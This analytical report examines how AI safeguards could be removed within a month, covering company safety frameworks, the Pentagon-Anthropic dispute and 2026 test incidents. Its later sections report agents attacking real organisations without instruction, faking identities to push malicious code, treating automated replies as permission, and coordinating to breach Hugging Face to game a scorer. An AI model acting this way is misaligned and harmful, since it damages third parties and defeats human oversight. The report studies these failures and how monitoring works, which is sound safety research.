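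A more cynical explanation is that calls for caution are good for business. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November. The second essay followed eleven days later, and Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent that day. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes similar timing in June, when Anthropic called for a slowdown days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for the share sale. Regulation could also help established companies. Audits and evaluators cost small rivals more in proportion to their size, an exemption from competition law would let the leading companies coordinate, and the export controls that Amodei supports would hold back Chinese competitors.

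*Same Song, New Ticker* makes a stronger point, that outsiders cannot verify the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pre-training start, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work. The delay was also not new, since Anthropic had already told investors, in the business risks section of its 26 October prospectus, that it had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month.

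But the prospectus also counts in Anthropic's favour, because a false statement in it would carry legal risk. The blogger therefore accepts that something was probably delayed. He also warns against reading too much into the share price, since index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close. Amodei's proposal would leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of liability. Those would be odd choices for a company that only wanted protection from competitors and courts. A financial interest is a good reason to distrust what a company says about its motives, but it doesn't show that the delay was made up or that the proposed laws would be bad.

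Companies may also have helped create the competitive pressure they cite. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, says that AI companies stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report by Axios. This weakens competition as an excuse for relaxing safeguards, but not the prediction that companies will relax them under competition, because the pressure affects developers whatever its source.

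The pauses probably did not slow progress at the frontier much. METR estimated in November, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data, that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate came after the summer's pauses but too early to measure the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a safe slowdown probably requires an international agreement.

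### Chinese developers

Chinese developers have published far less about their safeguards, which makes it hard to compare old rules with new ones. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risks, gave failing grades to DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, the two Chinese companies in its *AI Safety Index*. The index rewards voluntary disclosure, which is less customary in China, where companies answer more to state regulation. The grades are therefore better evidence of how little the companies disclosed than of how carefully they worked, and they are more than a year old.

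Several Chinese developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of their leading models, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy. This practice matters more for sudden changes because a developer can't pause or monitor copies that strangers run, and it can't reliably withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. OpenAI could pause its models in September because they ran on computers it controlled. If a model with published weights had dangerous capabilities, its release might also meet the condition in OpenAI's framework for relaxing requirements.

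### Which safeguards would go first

A single release could thus loosen several companies' frameworks within the same month. If a rival released a highly capable model with few protections, OpenAI could confirm this, announce an adjustment and lower its requirements to just above the rival's. Anthropic, having lost its lead, would no longer have to consider a pause. Neither company would be breaking its rules, because both sets of rules already allow for this situation.

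Lower requirements are still some way from loss of control, and there is no recorded example of either company switching off the monitoring of a powerful model because a rival had moved ahead. The companies weakened safeguards that cause long delays, namely the pledge to stop training and, if the Financial Times was right, months of testing. Automatic monitoring slows development much less, and both companies added to it. This fits the expectation that developers under pressure drop the safeguards that slow them most. It also suggests that the most exposed of the new safeguards is OpenAI's ban on internet access for research agents. The agents can do less without access, so the ban slows work every day, and OpenAI's managers can lift it whenever they choose.

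## How governments can have safeguards lifted

A government under geopolitical pressure may also want a developer's safeguards removed. The American government has five main ways to get them removed from an existing model. It can demand different contract terms, exclude the developer from government purchasing, use emergency production powers, issue direct orders, or change how it runs a copy of the model on its own systems. In early 2026 the Trump administration tried or threatened the first four against Anthropic, and it already had the means to do the fifth.

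### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments were putting less weight on AI safety well before the dispute. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that the word "safety" doesn't appear in a 2025 statement on AI by the G7, a group of seven large democracies. It attributes this to the Trump administration's influence, geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success. Trump can't be the only cause, since France turned against European rules for general-purpose AI in 2023, about 18 months after proposing them.

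The Pentagon went further in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, describes military AI as a race and asks staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An imperfectly aligned AI is one that doesn't reliably do what people intend. The memorandum includes these instructions:

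- The department should be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and this is a main criterion for buying models in future.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" will meet monthly, with authority to waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. The memorandum counts testing and certification among the possible barriers.
- Within 180 days, by 8 July, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

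The 30 days start when a developer releases a model, after the developer has run its own tests. The memorandum directs officials to favor speed when caution would cause delay, though it doesn't order anyone to switch off monitoring.

The Pentagon was already negotiating similar terms with Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, arguing that existing law was not written for surveillance by AI and that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

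The Pentagon objected that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions only if the Pentagon called them in real time for permission. This objection is serious, because stopping to make a phone call during a battle could get people killed. However, the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

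On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating it as essential to national security. Anthropic said that the government had never before applied the supply chain label to an American company.

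Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. Anthropic still kept both restrictions. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours.

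### How quickly each power works

A new contract term can take effect the day both sides sign. It can remove a safeguard without any engineering if the safeguard exists only in the contract, as Anthropic's limits on military use did. Anthropic couldn't enforce those limits technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. A developer can refuse the change, but the government can then look for a supplier that accepts its terms. The Pentagon's demand mattered even though Anthropic rejected it, because every other supplier knew what the department wanted.

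Exclusion from purchasing also takes effect quickly, at least formally. Hegseth's designation applied immediately, and the department gave its offices 180 days from 5 March to remove Anthropic's products. But exclusion doesn't lift any safeguard. It works mainly as a threat, and a government that carries it out loses the model it wanted. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael still emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". By April, according to news reports that the court cites, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

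The threat is greater if the company could also lose its other customers. Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Government lawyers later described the ban much more narrowly than Hegseth had. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. But a smaller company might have given in before the lawyers clarified the order.

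A government could use emergency production powers to compel the developer to cooperate. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* explains that the Defense Production Act lets the White House compel a domestic company to produce goods on national defence grounds. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act, so no court has decided whether it covers a demand like his. The answer may depend on the kind of safeguard. If only a contract forbids some use, the government could order the same model on different terms, perhaps within days or a few weeks. If the restriction was trained into the model, the developer would have to make a different model. It could argue in court that it sells no such product, and even if it lost, retraining would take time.

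Direct orders work fastest inside the government. Agencies began blocking Claude on the day of Trump's post. An order to a private company needs a legal basis, and courts can strike it down, but they may take longer than a month. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. Officials can also refuse an order they think is unlawful, but this is hard to rely on in a crisis.

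Finally, the government could change how it runs a model on its own systems. It could give the model more tools, connect it to more networks or let it act without human approval, all within a day. The Pentagon's version of Claude has a monitor that records risk scores, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic also can't alter the deployed model or shut it down. The developer might therefore never learn of the change, so only the government's own rules, staff and overseers could prevent it.

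Safeguards trained into the model would remain. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the agency needed help from Anthropic and its partners to fix this. To remove such refusals itself, a government would need access to the model's weights and people who can retrain it. A deployed copy also doesn't change by itself, so the department can test it before use if it takes the time.

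### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two laws to designate it. In late March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the measures before her. In her final ruling on 27 August, six months after Trump's and Hegseth's posts, she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process, and misused the procurement law behind the first designation. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude through a back door after deployment.

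The other designation, under a 2018 supply-chain law, stayed in force. On 8 April, during what it called an active military conflict, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation. It upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that these would stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary.

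Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her objection matters beyond Anthropic because all careful developers train their models to refuse some tasks. If those refusals can justify excluding a supplier, military suppliers have a financial reason to train their models not to refuse, even without an order.

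The majority's reasoning has a weak point. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court relied partly on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates. But Judge Lin had found that Anthropic can't update a deployed Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using. Tests could still miss a hidden change, but this applies to every developer's models.

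On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the D.C. ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

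### Missiles rushed into service in October 1962

The pressure on Anthropic built up over months, but in a military crisis officials may have only days to decide which precautions to keep. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he told the public on 22 October. The US Air Force was still installing its first Minuteman missiles, at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and it hurried some of them onto alert before the crisis ended on 28 October.

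Engineers had designed the Minuteman so that crews in two separate launch control centres had to agree before launching a missile, which prevented a single crew from starting a nuclear war. But only one centre was ready, so officers and technicians improvised controls that let it launch the missiles alone. They gained a few more usable missiles within days but gave up the protection of requiring a second crew's agreement.

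The crisis passed without an unauthorised launch, but the record doesn't show whether military discipline made up for the missing safeguard or the forces were lucky. Sagan describes many dangerous incidents in the American nuclear forces and argues that complex organisations can't make serious accidents impossible, however hard they try. Whatever prevented a launch in this case, professionals who understood the danger of a nuclear weapon removed a central safeguard within days when they feared being caught unprepared.

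A government that expected an attack might likewise connect a powerful AI model to military networks before monitoring was ready, or let it act without waiting for human approval. As with the Minuteman, the hard work would already be done, and the last step would need only a few people and some improvised changes.

Lifting a superhuman AI's safeguards may be harder to reverse than lifting a missile's. The Air Force could restore the second control once it was ready, because a missile doesn't make plans or resist being taken off alert. A superhuman AI might use a few days of access to copy itself or disable its monitors, and then nobody could undo the decision. Removing its safeguards may also give power to the AI itself, whereas removing the missile's gave new power to the officers in the single control centre.

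### The threat of sabotage

Fear could also hold governments back, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state would see a rival's bid for AI dominance as a threat to its own survival, whether or not the rival kept control of its AI, and would therefore try to sabotage the project. It might start with spying and covert interference in training, then move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to bombing.

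If each side can do this to the other, neither gains much from racing ahead. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. Its proposals for keeping the arrangement stable include making the steps of escalation clear in advance, building data centres away from cities, and helping states verify what their rivals are doing.

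Critics doubt that the analogy holds. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) argues that states can't reliably tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, because they can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, 2025) questions whether sabotage would be dependable enough to deter anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, 2025) replies that deterrence can survive uncertainty and that the alternatives are worse. Nuclear deterrence survived a good deal of uncertainty, but nuclear powers at least knew that their rivals had bombs.

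The threat could slow the race or make a project rush to finish, probably depending on how far along the project is. In 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced it to use a slower technical method. A threatened AI project might similarly hide and spread out its work. If it still needed months of training in a large data centre, hiding would slow it down, and the data centre would be a visible target for its rival.

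The threat of sabotage is less useful if the model already exists, because there is no long training run to interrupt and a government can change the model's permissions within days, perhaps before a rival notices. A government that expects an attack might also copy the model to many sites and start using it before it loses the chance. Sabotage could therefore delay the development of a model but lead a government to lift the safeguards on an existing one sooner.

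### Talks, promises and laws

Direct communication might reduce this pressure. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments planned another exchange by November. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

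A hotline between two governments for AI incidents suits a crisis that lasts days. If an AI escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, the first government could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, for a similar reason. But a hotline doesn't let either government check what the other is doing with its models, and it doesn't restrict those models.

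Mutual distrust will make limits hard to negotiate. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American security. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" only hamper global governance of AI. Analysts in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describe the American calls as an attempt to turn a temporary lead into permanent rules. They also point out that the companies were still buying enormous amounts of computing power.

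This reading has some basis, since Amodei wants to keep the controls on chip exports to China, but it leaves out the training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced in August. If the Chinese government believes its own newspaper, it has little reason to slow down in return, whatever the companies' motives, and suspicion alone could keep both sides racing.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could still make it harder to hide the removal of safeguards. But the accord constrains companies, so it offers little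 protection if the government wants the safeguards removed.

Laws for developers have a similar gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, and a one-month transition could be over by then. New York's RAISE Act adds duties for developers from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. In 2025, Congress considered blocking most state AI laws, as Kraus notes, and it could try again. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

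A law binding the government's own use of AI would be a stronger safeguard. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that don't come from a statute. If Congress required human approval for certain actions by military AI, the board could not waive that rule at its monthly meeting, and an official who ignored the rule would be breaking the law.

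## What an existing model can do once its safeguards are off

The danger of removing a model's safeguards depends on how capable the model is and how prone it is to act outside its instructions. Testers learned a good deal about both in 2026 by routinely running the strongest models with some protections off. Some models broke into a well-defended simulated network, and some attacked real people and organisations although nobody had told them to. As far as public reports show, none kept what it had gained once people intervened.

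### Safeguards around a model and inside it

Some safeguards are separate from the model. A classifier checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that keeps an agent away from other systems. Monitoring software tracks what an agent does. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the monitoring software for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can also pause or end a task.

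Developers can switch these safeguards off for a chosen user without changing the model. They do so for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI says in its *Incident Report* that it has often turned off developers' classifiers and allowed internet access to find out the most a model can do.

Other safeguards are built into the model. Developers train it to refuse some requests and to stay within the limits of a task, and they may leave dangerous material out of its training data. Undoing this requires further training, called fine-tuning, which usually takes far less compute than the original training and so might delay a determined developer by only days or weeks. In October, AISI reported that leaving out dangerous data worked well for protein models with published weights, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning.

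A model's trained restraint can also weaken without anyone deciding to remove it. OpenAI found this when it reviewed the training of the model that led the July attack on Hugging Face. During one training run, the model probed systems outside its task more and more often, because doing so sometimes earned a reward.

AISI's tests removed the outer safeguards but left the models' training in place, so the results show how well training alone restrains them. A model without either safeguard might behave worse.

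### Hacking ability with the filters off

AISI's hardest test of hacking ability, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional research company. The network has modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. An agent starts with a connection but no login details and must gain administrator control of the research section. AISI spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

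Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved a cybersecurity simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about eleven weeks later, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

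The test was easier than a real attack. The network was small and had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warns that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured, since better tools or a larger budget could improve the results.

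AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, without the public version's filters. OpenAI replied that it had released the model with stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. Nobody has published a Zero Energy result with those safeguards on, so the test measures the hacking ability they are meant to block, but not how reliably they block it.

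### Attacks that nobody asked for

Hacking ability is more worrying in a model that attacks things it was not told to attack. In September, AISI gave models a security test inside a simulated internet, again with classifiers off. It counted how often they went beyond the test and completed a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

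Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain listed systems, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on other systems.

AISI had seen similar behaviour on the real internet in July. To compare two simulated networks, it ran seven models on them, 122 times in all, with internet access. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21 per cent) and one of the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent). In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious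 code, but the maintainer refused.

AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI was relying on general network security monitoring, which wasn't designed to watch the agents as they worked. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led agents to treat the task as impossible to solve within its limits. That can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

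In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic replayed the worst of the Mythos 5 runs and let several models continue it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Every replay began partway through a run that had gone wrong, so the 83 per cent doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would attack in ordinary use. But the gap between models shows how much the danger of removing the same filters depends on the model.

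Which model behaves worse also depends on the task. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports another simulation, in which a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol over 54,218 tasks. Astra was flagged less than half as often as Sol there, but it completed attacks more than four times as often in AISI's hacking simulation. A developer that judged Astra only by Socket's results would badly underestimate how often it completes attacks in AISI's simulation.

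### The same model with and without its safeguards

Most of these tests have no runs with safeguards on to compare with the runs without them. The most direct comparison comes from OpenAI. After the attack on Hugging Face, it built a test that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task during a hacking exercise. Giving the model the standing instructions and supporting software of OpenAI's commercial coding product could reduce the rate to less than 1 per cent of what it was with only the light, general instructions that OpenAI uses when it evaluates research models.

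OpenAI calls this result preliminary, and the hundredfold reduction seems to describe the best case. If it holds up, relying on these safeguards under pressure would be risky, because a few pages of instructions and some supporting software are among the easiest protections to remove. A change of settings that takes minutes could make the same model a hundred times as likely to attack outside systems. Even with the safeguards on, such attacks remain possible when a developer runs tens of thousands of agents.

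OpenAI also tested its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, on records from the Hugging Face incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in those records. Anthropic similarly says its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Each company was judging its own safeguards on an incident it already knew about, and catching a new kind of misbehaviour as it happens is harder.

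### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, without the safeguards it uses for customers. It intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release, was responsible for most of this activity. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

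The agents were trying to get a passing score. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI says the agents went looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Neither account suggests that the agents wanted Hugging Face's computers for any longer-term purpose.

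On 11 and 12 July, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access in several parts of the company's systems. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended at once, but OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the attack, so it didn't stop them in response.

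Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Three days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had left, and Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken the same ones. OpenAI then stopped the evaluation, cut off the message board and deleted the administrator accounts agents had created. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every version of the research model, but it later found one more and shut that down on 29 July, three weeks after the agents had reached the internet.

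Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. An alert on 27 June led staff to the message board then in use, but they decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July they took a compromised system offline, but hacking tests resumed two days later. On 19 July, agents running a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. OpenAI had fixed individual faults before it understood that the agents were working together.

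Other incidents happened during tests in 2026. Anthropic found four in exercises that one outside partner had built. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic searched its records and found no other case as severe. In September, Australia's prime minister said an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened files that weren't public. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after incidents like these.

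### Capabilities that developers withhold

Developers have also kept some capabilities from the public. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected technology companies and providers of critical infrastructure, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. It also limited Mythos 5 to approved organisations. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and initially restricted access to it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

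OpenAI released Astra widely but limited its hacking functions. The *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level of hacking ability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test of 20 recent high-severity flaws, Astra also found and exploited two that nobody had reported.

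A single decision could open such a model to everyone within a day. Access can change quickly in both directions. In June the American government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access. By 30 June the government had lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited group.

Withholding a model also doesn't always keep outsiders from using it, and rivals catch up. Outsiders gained access to Mythos through a contractor, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). In July, AISI found that two recent models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Withholding a capability therefore gives defenders some months to fix their systems, which they would lose if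 it were released suddenly.

Releasing a withheld model to everyone could cause a wave of break-ins within a month. But a release would not make the model any smarter, and approved users already have it. None of these models is known to be superhuman. For a release to lead to uncontrolled superhuman AI within a month, the model would have to be far more capable in general than public evidence suggests any model is in 2026.

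### Whether people lost control

The programmer Simon Willison finds it unsurprising that AISI's agents attacked real targets, since AISI had given them internet access and disabled the filters. In his view, testers chose the conditions that made the July attacks possible. The agents didn't break out of AISI's sandboxes, and AISI found no evidence of harm, as Scientific American also reports. The runs stopped when AISI and OpenAI decided to end them, so people had not lost control.

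But people can use a shutdown switch only if they know that something is wrong. OpenAI could have ended the attack on Hugging Face at any time, but it didn't learn that it was involved until a week after the attack was over. An agent with longer-term aims could have used the days before OpenAI found out to prepare for being discovered. AISI concedes that several of its own cases were close calls in which people's alertness made the difference, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

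Short tests may also miss the worst behaviour. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour safety review before using it widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

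Models can also recognise tests, so a test can overstate or understate the danger. It may overstate the danger if a model attacks because it believes that its targets are simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this belief explained the model's actions by recreating the July test as a simulation. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but its attack rate did not fall. When they asked the model directly, it often said that an attack would harm real people, yet it frequently attacked in the same situations. The belief seems to be more an excuse than a cause, though the model might have recognised that this experiment was also a simulation.

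A model that behaves well because it recognises a test would seem less dangerous than it is. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. If recognition explains much of it, a developer could see good test results, remove a safeguard that seemed unnecessary, and only then learn that it was needed.

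Even then, the developer could shut the model down as long as it ran only on computers the developer controlled. The agents at OpenAI and AISI accessed other people's systems but still depended on developer-controlled computers.

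## How much more computing power could reach an AI in a month

A developer that runs a model on ten times as many chips can have it work on ten times as many problems at once, without changing the model. Whether anyone could get that many chips within a month depends mostly on who controls existing chips.

### Meanings of hardware overhang

"Hardware overhang" usually refers to the hardware available to run a finished AI. If enough chips already exist when the software arrives, one powerful AI can quickly become many, according to *Hardware overhang*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. If hardware is still expensive when the software arrives, the first powerful AI is expensive to run and remains rare.

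Other writers apply the term to training. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and had permission, especially through larger training runs.

Training can also leave an overhang in the first sense. The page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that building an AI may take far more compute than running it. When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies of the AI.

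Within thirty days, chips for running a model matter more than chips for training one, because a developer can start extra copies in hours or days. A large training run usually takes months, and a larger one helps only after it has finished.

### Chips that a developer already has

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's computing power, estimated how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025 (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100 (*AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

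| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

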